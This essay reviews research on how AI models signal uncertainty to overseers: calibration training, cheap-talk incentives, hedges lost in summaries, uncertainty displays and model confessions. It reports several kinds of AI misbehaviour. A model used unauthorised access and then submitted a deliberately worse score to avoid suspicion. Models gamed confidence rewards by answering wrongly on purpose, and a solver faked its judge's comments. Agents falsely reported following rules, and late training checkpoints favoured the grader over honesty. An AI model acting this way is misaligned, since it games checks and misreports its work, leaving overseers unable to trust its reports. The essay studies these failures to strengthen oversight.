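Even without training on biographies, the model expressed fairly well-calibrated doubts throughout the ones it wrote. Its biographies were also more accurate than those of the model trained only to be factual, but partly because more of its claims were imprecise. Some of the doubts were misleading. The model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is from South Africa, so a reader who took the hedge seriously would have checked only the wrong countries.

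### Turning approval into a penalty

A simpler idea is to keep ordinary human feedback but reverse the reward when a person approves an answer that is provably wrong. The model would then lose reward for convincing someone of a falsehood. With $p$ again as the share of answers that are right, the earlier formula for approval becomes

$$p \, a_{\text{right}} - (1-p) \, a_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the earlier example, more convincing wrong answers raised overall approval from 55% to 65%. With the reversed reward, they would lower the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.05.

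The hope is that the model would learn a general tendency to be good at finding the truth but bad at persuading people of errors. If that tendency extended to questions with no provable answer, such as those in moral philosophy, even a very capable model would be less likely to talk people into a mistaken view. Training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make them behave badly in other ways, so training them on a narrow kind of good behaviour might improve their behaviour more broadly.

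This is a rough sketch with serious problems. Reinforcement learning may not teach the model to be convincing only when it is right. The model might write unpersuasively just to earn the reward, and still argue well for false claims when nobody can prove them false. The training might even increase the overall risk. Developers would also need people to approve wrong answers during training, which is harder to arrange if the checkable questions are easy.

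LACIE is a similar but more developed method. It too treats an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome, but it also rewards the model for signalling doubt.

### What if there is no answer key?

All of these methods need to know the truth about something.

| Method | How it learns what is true | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR and ConfTuner | A right-or-wrong label for every training answer | Nothing |
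| LoVeC | A model that checks sentences against documents | Documents on each topic |
| RALC | Labels for a sample of answers | A confidence estimate and a list of hedges |
| LACIE | An answer key | A listener model |
| Band and colleagues' method | Related questions with known answers | A reader model |
| Penalised approval | Proof that an approved answer is wrong | Human raters |

Some methods need few labels. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 models whether their own answers were true and recorded the probability of "true". They used 2,000 labelled trivia questions to correct these probabilities, converted them into phrases such as "highly unlikely", and trained the models to add those phrases to their answers. The phrases were well calibrated on trivia, especially when they came after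 the answer. Removing wrong answers from the training data made little difference, so the labels mattered mainly for correcting the probabilities.

The approach didn't work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The models' judgements of their own answers were poorly calibrated. Correcting them with the 100 labelled questions available didn't help enough, so the researchers left TruthfulQA out of the training. If a model has learned a popular mistake, it may also judge the mistaken answer to be correct.

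A developer could also have a model produce the labels. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as LoVeC's fact-checker with a frozen copy of the model they were training, the results were only slightly worse and still better than LUQ's. But the copy could check each answer against web pages about the topic, which the model didn't see when it wrote the answer. No such pages exist for a new scientific claim or the cause of the shop's double charges.

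The first stage of Band and colleagues' method estimates a model's confidence from how often its repeated samples agree, which requires no labels. But a model trained only on agreement would learn to sound sure of any mistake it repeats across samples.

### Does the training carry over?

Where labels don't exist, a developer has to train on checkable questions and hope that the model behaves the same way on others. The evidence that it will is partly encouraging. After LACIE training on trivia, an automatic judge rated 55% of Mistral-7B's TruthfulQA answers truthful, up from 27%, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, as more of the answers were some form of "I don't know."

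The calibration of confidence figures carries over less well to new kinds of questions. The Llama model trained with ConfTuner had a calibration error of 4 points on both HotpotQA and trivia, but 13 on maths problems and 20 on TruthfulQA, though all four errors were lower than before training. RLCR's error rose from 3 points on HotpotQA to 21 on new question sets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

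But RLCR's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones barely changed, with an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new sets. In an unfamiliar subject, an overseer shouldn't take the model's "80%" literally, but could still start by checking the answers with the lowest confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, this ability did weaken, with AUC falling from 0.67 on maths to 0.60 on other subjects.

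If a model's confidence still ranks its answers well in a new subject but the percentages are off, a few labeled answers from that subject could correct the percentages. The shop's owner could run the agent on old faults with known causes, find that only half of its diagnoses at 80% confidence are right, and adjust its wording to match. RALC's correction sometimes worked even when Yeh and colleagues fitted it to a different set of questions, and in some cases it worked better than one fitted to the matching set. They attribute this to the models being overconfident in both subjects or underconfident in both. If a model were overconfident in one subject and underconfident in the other, a borrowed correction would make the percentages less accurate.

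Researchers ran all these tests on questions whose answers they knew, since they couldn't have measured calibration otherwise. The tests show how well the training carries over to new subjects, but not how well it carries over to questions that nobody can check. Most of the tests also used small models and short answers, and the researchers never trained an agent to report on hours of its own work.

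A closer test would use work that can only be checked some time after the model reports on it. A developer could train an agent on faults with known causes, record how confidently it diagnoses new ones, and wait to see which repairs last. For the shop, that would mean adding the lock to the order queue and counting the double charges over the following month.

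## How could a show of doubt become misleading?

A hedge helps an overseer only if the model hedges because it is unsure. A model can hedge honestly and still hedge the wrong claims, but the problem is worse if the model's tone depends on what earns approval, or if its honest doubts disappear before anyone reads them.

A show of doubt could become misleading in at least five ways. Researchers have clearly demonstrated that hedges can disappear when another model rewrites a text. A model could also hedge everything, and researchers have observed a similar behavior in which a model deliberately answers wrongly and reports low confidence. The other three possibilities are that a model learns what sways a listener model but not people, sounds modest to win trust, or builds a record of honesty before stating a confident falsehood. These three are still predictions, though studies of people and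 of other kinds of training make them plausible.

### Why tone is cheap

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. A model's tone fits this description, because "the double charges come from a race condition" is as easy to write as "they may come from a race condition", whatever the evidence. If overseers accept the first version more often and the model isn't penalised when it is wrong, training for acceptance will favour it every time, and readers will learn nothing from the wording about how strong the evidence is.

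An illustration with made-up numbers shows how much punishment it takes to prevent this. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gains 1 if the overseer accepts it and 0 otherwise. The overseer accepts answers that sound sure, rejects those that sound doubtful, and audits a random 10% of the accepted ones. When an audit finds an error, the model forfeits its gain and pays a penalty $L$. The chance of this is $0.1 \times 0.7 = 7\%$, so on average a bluff earns

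$$0.93 \times 1 - 0.07\,L$$

Bluffing raises the model's expected reward unless the penalty $L$ exceeds about 13, so even a penalty ten times as large as the gain would be too small. If the overseer audited every accepted answer, a penalty of 0.43 would be enough. Gains and penalties here represent training rewards, which can teach a model to bluff whether or not it has anything like a wish to be believed.

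Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how human advisers' confidence affects people who can find out whether the advice is right and people who can't. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either confident or unsure, and either always right or always wrong. The table shows how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

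| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

People given free feedback followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers whether or not the advice was right.

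When people had to pay for feedback, they bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five with a confident adviser and 1.58 times with an unsure one, so they checked the confident adviser less than half as often. If the audit rate for confident-sounding answers in the illustration fell in the same proportion, from 10% to 4%, the penalty would have to exceed about 35 to stop the bluffing.

Confidence-matched writing encourages this shift, because it is meant to direct overseers' checks to the hedged claims. Overseers who use it should therefore still check some unhedged claims at random.

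A confident witness can become less credible than an uncertain one once an error comes to light, according to *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students each read a court transcript in which the witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible at first, but less credible after learning that the witness was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. The other experiment, in which 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident, found the same reversal.

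A bluff can therefore damage an expert's reputation, but only if someone discovers the error. Even then, concern for reputation may not make experts fully honest. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) mathematically modelled an expert who wants to appear well informed. They concluded that such an expert typically doesn't want to report truthfully, and can credibly communicate only part of what they know.

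### Hedging everything to avoid blame

If hedged errors go unpunished, a harsh penalty for confident errors creates a different incentive, which is to hedge even when the answer is probably right. Suppose the overseer in the illustration never penalises hedged answers and accepts half of them, roughly the share of hedged wrong answers that Kim's participants accepted. With a penalty of 100 for a confident error, the model would earn more by hedging every answer that was less than about 95% likely to be right.

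People's reactions give human advisers a similar incentive. In another experiment by Sah and colleagues, 184 people learned the true weights after each of the first five photographs, then later rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. Sounding unsure raised the rating of advisers who had been wrong from 2.23 to 2.84, and lowered the rating of those who had been right from 4.00 to 3.67. As a rough estimate, advisers who cared only about this rating would do best to hedge everything if they were wrong more than about 35% of the time. According to *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), hedging offers this protection because someone who says "I guess that" avoids taking responsibility for whether the claim is true.

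Current models mostly have the opposite habit, as Sadi and colleagues found, but training designed to fix overconfidence could go too far.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme form of this problem, in which a badly designed reward leads a model to deliberately give a wrong answer, or none, and report low confidence.

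RLCR avoids this incentive, but doubling its Brier penalty would bring it back. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right would then have an expected reward of

$$p - 2p(1-p)$$

For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, this is −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on the question. The same is true of every answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. Tan and colleagues found that models sometimes exploited rewards with this kind of flaw when trained on practical question sets, while rewards without the flaw were resistant to this exploitation.

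In their analysis, a sound reward must meet three conditions. First, higher stated confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Second, the expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Third, an answer that is more likely to be right must have a higher expected reward.

A reward can meet all these conditions and still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of their designs gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer stated with confidence $q$, and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 80%, a model that states 95% loses about 0.13 in expected reward, while one that states 65% loses about 0.04. The Brier penalty would treat the two mistakes equally. Stating the true chance still gives the highest expected reward, but training is never perfect, and in Tan and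 colleagues' experiments rewards like this tended to produce less confident models than the alternatives did.

An overseer could also ask for a ranking of claims from most to least doubtful. Even a model that hedges every claim would then have to show which ones it doubts more than others. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* gives a theoretical reason to expect rankings to be more credible than hedges. It proves that, under certain conditions, even a biased expert can make credible comparative statements, because exaggerating one thing means playing down another. A ranking can guide an overseer's checks, but it can't replace a confidence level because it doesn't show whether the most doubtful claim is 90% or 20% likely to be right.

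### Swaying the listener model but not the reader

LACIE and similar methods reward a model based on how a listener model reacts to its answers. Training therefore favors whatever wording gets the best reaction from the listener model, and some of that wording may affect people differently or not at all.

A listener model reads every word of a report, so the shop's agent could satisfy it by placing all its doubts in one sentence at the end of a long limitations section. The listener model would lower its confidence, as the training intended. But a busy owner would read only the first paragraph and add the lock without seeing the doubts.

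Models can also respond to different features of a text than people do. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate whether another model's answers are right. Removing the hedges from every answer changed its AUC by only 0.0015, and adding hedges lowered it by 0.0185, although words like "maybe" make people judge an answer as less confident. This model learned to predict accuracy rather than readers' reactions, so it isn't a listener model, but a listener model might also rely on features that people don't notice.

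Using copies of the same model as speaker and listener creates another risk. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the listener then had especially great difficulty setting aside what it already knew. If the copies share a false belief, the listener may accept a wrong answer because it matches that belief, and the speaker never learns to express doubt. Hiding the answer reduces this problem, but the explanation could still reflect the shared misconception.

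Nobody has shown that a model trained to match its tone to its confidence has learned to fool its listener model in this way. LACIE's benefits also carried over to a small group of people. However, training against a model judge can produce such tricks, as when Kenton's solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Developers could make these tricks less useful by training with several different listener models and holding one out as a test. If the model's scores keep improving with the training listeners but not with the held-out one, the model is probably exploiting the training listeners' quirks.

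### Sounding modest to win trust

People trust speakers who admit doubt at the right moments, so admitting doubt is persuasive. In Tenney's experiment with the court transcript, a prosecution witness who made a mistake but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

A model could exploit this without saying anything false. The shop's agent might write that it isn't sure of the exact time of the first double charge, then state the race condition as a fact. The owner would think the agent was being careful and might check the diagnosis less, although the agent expressed doubt about a detail that hardly matters. In Jones's experiments, the models more often began by acknowledging the participant's view when they were arguing for a false answer, which hints at this pattern.

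A model has also held back to avoid looking suspicious, though not by hedging. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

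A model trained to be modest might hedge to help the reader, or because it expects a grader to reward hedges. It could write the same text during training in either case, so a developer couldn't tell the reason from the text alone. Højmark and colleagues developed a test to distinguish these possibilities and applied it to coding style and honesty.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded one behaviour, while users or the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed which behaviour each side favoured. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, its behaviour depends on what it believes will earn a reward.

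The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They began with matters of taste, such as whether Python code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preferences over those of users and the developer more than earlier versions did.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model could complete the work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

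The researchers didn't test hedges, so these results don't show that hedges also depend on what the model thinks the grader rewards. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a model with safety training might behave differently. But if a model's choice of quotation marks and its willingness to keep a promise both depend on what it thinks the grader rewards, its hedges could too. Such a model would express doubt when it expected the grader to score its calibration, but might sound sure when it expected the grader to score only whether it finished the task.

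A developer could use the same method to find out, with two copies of the model. One copy's documents would describe a grader that rewards confident reports and users who want frank ones, and the other copy's documents would describe the opposite. Asking the model directly would be less reliable, because when researchers put the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and followed the user.

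### An honest record, then a confident falsehood

If a model's plain statements have always been reliable, a false one can do more harm. In the experiment with 184 people, participants saw five more photographs after the first five, this time with no feedback and no confidence figure from the adviser. They moved 84% of the way towards the advice if the adviser had been right before, and 54% if the adviser had been wrong. Jones's participants likewise gave in to GPT-5 most often when it had always been right.

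People sometimes give up an immediate gain to build credibility. In the experimental joint venture in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), only the leader knew how profitable an investment was likely to be, and investing often benefited the leader more than the followers. To manage their credibility, leaders sometimes held back from recommending an investment that could have earned them money.

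There is no comparable evidence that a model has hedged honestly for a long time in order to be believed later. But the same pattern could arise without any plan. If developers reward honest hedges only on questions they can check, the model may be reliable on those and still sound sure of whatever pleases people on the rest. Its good record on the first group would then encourage overseers to trust it on the second, where that trust isn't justified.

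A rare falsehood would barely change a model's overall statistics. If 990 of its 1,000 unhedged claims are right, one more false claim lowers its accuracy from 99.0% to 98.9%. Random audits would probably miss the falsehood too, and a penalty that suits ordinary errors may be far too small to deter it. If a known falsehood is worth 100 to the model and the penalty is still about 13, the overseer would have to audit such claims about 88% of the time to remove the incentive. Overseers should therefore choose which claims to audit by how much harm an error would do, and give a good record little weight when the stakes are high.

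The overseer might also keep trusting the agent after discovering that its explanation was wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility also depends on whether a speaker was justified in believing the claim. *Speaker trustworthiness* reports that confident speakers who turned out to be wrong regained trust if they had had strong evidence, as when a witness mistakes someone for an identical twin. This is fair to speakers who make honest mistakes, but if the shop's agent had known that the race condition was the wrong explanation, it could still point to order 4417 afterwards and seem to have made a reasonable mistake.

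### Hedges that disappear in a summary

Even if a model hedges honestly, the overseer may read only another model's summary of its report. The shop's agent might write that two workers "may have claimed" order 4417 at the same moment, and a second agent might shorten this to "Cause: race condition. Fix: add a lock." The summary leaves out the first agent's doubt, even though neither agent tried to mislead anyone.

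Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, measured this loss in radiology, where phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" can determine whether a patient has further tests. Ansari had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways, then counted hedges in the 94 reports that originally contained any.

| Task | Average length compared with the original | Average loss of hedges |
|---|---|---|
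| Summary for the patient's record | 0.68 times | 43.7% |
| Rewrite in a standard format | 4.6 times | 32.3% |
| Rewrite as a teaching example | 3.7 times | 26.4% |

Shortening can't be the only cause, since the two longer versions also lost hedges on average. At least half of the reports in those two versions kept as many hedges as before, so the averages reflect heavy losses in the others. The count also relied on a fixed list of phrases, so it would miss a hedge that the model had reworded into a phrase not on the list.

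In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tracked individual findings instead of counting phrases. They labelled 9,184 findings from 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale that included "definitely absent", "possible" and "probable". Three models then summarised the documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients.

When a finding survived the rewriting, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of these findings into definite statements and made only 1% to 2% more doubtful. An automatic procedure that was about 82% accurate assigned the labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

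When the models were told to preserve uncertainty, the share of findings that kept their level of certainty rose to between 56% and 63% in summaries for clinicians, but only to between 43% and 48% in versions for patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level 78% of the time when asked directly, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why the models dropped the hedges.

Rewriting can also add signs of confidence. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) calls it "confidence laundering" when a model presents a weak analysis with the tables, error margins and assured prose of a strong one. People who weren't involved in the analysis then can't see how weak it is. Ashton makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

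A safer system would store each claim's confidence separately from the prose, so that it could be copied unchanged into a summary. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026) offers a possible starting point, a method that assigns each finding a probability using an expert-validated ranking of common hedges. A program could then reject any summary that states a diagnosis with a 40% probability as a fact.

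### Testing for misleading tone

One check is to compare how sure each claim sounds with a separate measure of the model's confidence. This can reveal bluffing, where the model sounds sure despite low measured confidence, and blanket hedging, where it sounds doubtful even about claims in which its measured confidence is high. The measure shouldn't depend on the wording, because hedging would then change both things being compared. An estimator like the one in *Pinocchio* would work because adding or removing hedges barely affects it.

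This check misses errors that the model makes confidently every time. It could also miss deliberate bluffs if the model has also learned to exaggerate its self-reported confidence. Developers can avoid both problems by planting errors or gaps, so that they know the truth in advance.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, swapped terms in 300 radiology reports for others with a different meaning, including terms that expressed how certain a diagnosis was. They then tested whether six models' summaries changed to match. They took the swaps from a list that a radiologist had checked, rather than having a model invent them. Even the best summariser, GPT-5-mini, failed to reflect 22.3% of the changes in certainty. However, another model checked the summaries, so some of these failures may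 be the checker's mistakes.

A developer can test a model's hedges by weakening its evidence. When Sadi and colleagues removed a crucial detail from their questions, the models still attempted 471 answers, but only 27 mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. For the shop's agent, a developer could prepare two sets of logs, one that shows the race condition happening and one with only indirect signs of it. The agent's report should sound more certain with the first set. The developer should also hide these tests among ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

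Neither check shows how people will react to the wording, so the model also needs testing with human readers who played no part in its training. One small panel isn't enough, because people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into the same hedge (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, 2025). The readers should see some claims in the model's own wording and others in flat prose that always sounds the same. If they accept more wrong claims in the model's wording, but no more correct ones, the wording is misleading them.

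## Is weaker prose better than plainly marking what is doubtful?

Weaker prose is probably worse than plainly marking doubt if it means vague wording or missing evidence, because both leave the overseer with less to check. But marking doubt doesn't always help. In recent experiments, showing people a model's uncertainty did not make them more accurate, and one way of showing it led them to check less. Giving them sources helped more, although most people never opened them.

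### Sources, explanations and contradictions

The experiment with the fictional model Theta in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* allows a direct comparison of several alternatives. Each participant saw eight yes-or-no answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

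| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Minutes spent when the answer was right | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

When shown sources alone, readers accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they spent an extra 11 seconds on right answers and 30 seconds on wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that benefit, but it also led readers to reject fewer right answers.

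The better choice therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If people reacted the same way at any error rate, they would decide correctly most often with sources alone when the model was wrong more than about 43% of the time. Below that rate, sources with an explanation would do better. If a false acceptance did five times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold would fall to about 13%. So removing explanations from a fairly reliable model could easily do more harm than good.

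Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. So even people who looked at a source usually accepted the wrong answer. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's mistakes unusually believable. On the other hand, the links mostly led to accurate pages, whereas a real model might cite a page that repeats its mistake.

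Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

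Developers shouldn't add contradictions on purpose, but a model shouldn't hide real ones either. If the shop's agent finds a log entry that doesn't fit a race condition, it should include that entry in the report.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested ways to display uncertainty without changing the prose. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older model that answered half of them wrong. One group saw only the model's answers. Another also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

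| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% |
| One score for the answer | 55.1% | 23.4% |
| Diagram with a score for each argument | 51.9% | 18.0% |
| Highlighted words | 57.3% | 11.4% |

No display significantly changed people's accuracy or how long they took. Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% but didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some participants found that the red words guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

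The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers, so the diagram apparently raised doubts that they didn't investigate.

First-person hedges had done better on similar questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw them accepted about 52% of wrong answers overall, compared with 67% for people who saw none. This doesn't prove that words work better than displays, because the participants in the newer study all had to have a degree and accepted only 52% of wrong answers even without a display. The displayed scores were also the model's own, and the researchers deliberately left them overconfident to match what current products might show.

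People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

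Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence scores, confident or doubtful wording, and sources all had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, so it can't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

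An owner could therefore misread a label of "40%" on the shop's bug report as "40% of this diagnosis is correct". A sentence such as "this diagnosis is more likely wrong than right" is harder to misread.

A mark may also need to come with a reason for the doubt and a suggested response. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, explains each doubt and suggests a response. They tested it with 18 people who, much like overseers, could do only a limited amount of checking. People checked more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence cues, spread their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, but the result supports explaining doubts in reports, for example by mentioning that a retry could leave the same trace in the logs.

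### Leaving out the doubtful part

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) provides the best evidence for weakening a text instead of marking it. In the study, 148 IBM employees each read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in one of five versions. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. A link to the person's Wikipedia page was available throughout.

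| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Original text | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% |

The researchers made a fact vague by replacing it with a less precise one that wasn't wrong. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People who read the vague or shortened versions were significantly better at judging statements than people who saw the wrong facts highlighted, and they trusted the system more. The vague version led to fewer false acceptances than the highlighted one, and false rejections didn't differ significantly between versions.

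Oddly, pointing out the errors seems to have made people worse at judging statements. This may be because people who saw orange highlights checked Wikipedia less. They opened the link 37% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups, though this difference was not significant.

Do and Geyer's experiment depended on knowing exactly which facts were wrong. They used labels from human fact-checkers, so everything they removed was false. If a model without such labels removes every claim it gives a 40% chance of being true, four in ten of the claims it removes will be true.

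The vague biographies also differ from the deliberately weak bug report. "Another country in the 1950s" is a plain statement of something the evidence supports, while "it might be something to do with the order queue" is both vague and doubtful. If the shop's agent is confident that the fault lies in how the system hands out or retries orders, it could say so plainly, then offer the race condition as a guess and cite order 4417 as evidence.

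### Eight ways to give advice

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared styles of argument. They asked 98 people to judge 40 claims true or false, such as that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice, written by the researchers in one of eight styles.

The direct style gave the most relevant evidence. The step-by-step style used that evidence to argue that the wall didn't need the strength of reinforced concrete, since it only had to withstand swords and spears, and that builders of that period used stone and earth. Other styles left out the decisive fact, surrounded it with distracting context, added absurd details or asked questions.

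Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Direct advice and step-by-step explanation did best, though the paper is inconsistent about which ranked higher. Step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 22 points and took about 12 seconds longer than direct advice. Probing questions took about 18 seconds longer than direct advice and brought no improvement.

Participants liked the style with distracting context best, but it produced no significant gain. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't help. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would therefore have picked the wrong style, just as a developer might drop hedges because they make people less willing to use a system.

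Accuracy rose by 18 points when the advice included absurd details and by 13 when it left out the decisive fact, but these gains may not mean that weaker advice helped people tell true claims from false ones. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so someone who called every claim false would have scored 65%, well above the participants' first guesses. Weaker advice could have raised scores just by making people more suspicious.

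The study was also exploratory. Each style was always tested on its own five claims, so a style may have done well because its claims were easier. The styles differed in how much information they contained as well as in wording, and the researchers didn't check whether participants noticed the distortions. These results justify testing step-by-step explanations further, but not withholding facts.

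### A separate report that admits faults

A model could leave its main answer unchanged and write a second report about what it did wrong. OpenAI researchers have trained models to do this. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a confession in which the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, judges whether it achieved this and notes any uncertainties. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the answer. The shop's agent could therefore earn full reward for a persuasive bug report, then earn more by admitting that it had made up the number of milliseconds.

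A judge model scores the confessions, and the model being trained might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. If a convincing confession earns 1 point, and the judge believes an honest admission 80% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, the model earns 0.8 points on average by admitting a fault and 0.5 by denying it. An admission should be easy to verify because it points to a particular fault, whereas the judge must search the whole answer to confirm that nothing went wrong.

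One test of this used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of a required length, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, and almost all were correct by the end.

With a confession, the overseer knows exactly what to check and doesn't have to interpret the model's tone. But confessions work best when the model knows it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they failed because they were genuinely confused. The shop's agent might admit that it invented the milliseconds but not that its diagnosis was wrong, because it believed the diagnosis. Hedges are still useful for that kind of error if the model is at least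 somewhat unsure.

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues suggests that the model might learn to admit only the faults that a human checker would have noticed. If it confesses to something minor and says that nothing worse happened, verifying that claim is as hard as checking the original work. The researchers' results don't rule out such selective confession, because the faults in the counting test were easy to see once someone pointed them out.

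Without a reward for admitting failure, models vary unpredictably in how often they admit it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers restarted training from the same halfway point and changed only the random sampling, that share still ranged from 11% to 88%.

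Feng and colleagues narrowed this range by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Developers can't assume that a new version reports its failures as often as the last one, even if it scores the same on the task.

Ordinary final reports vary just as much between models. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents broke rules during office-style work and then reported on it. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported having followed the rules in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10.

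Models can also confess to things they didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, Llama 3.3 70B admitted to habits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A false confession wastes an overseer's time, much as a needless hedge does. These studies measured how often models confess but not how overseers respond, so the effect of confessions on false acceptances is unknown.

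### Can a text be clear and unpersuasive at once?

People who want models to write more clearly argue that this would help overseers understand other models' work and let people keep up with fast-moving AI work for longer before they had to hand decisions over to models. They also argue that it would make dishonesty easier to recognise, because a misleading report from a model known to write clearly is less likely to be an accident.

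Deliberately weak prose would remove that last advantage. When the shop's owner read a muddled report, they couldn't tell whether the agent was unsure, had written badly by mistake, or was hiding something.

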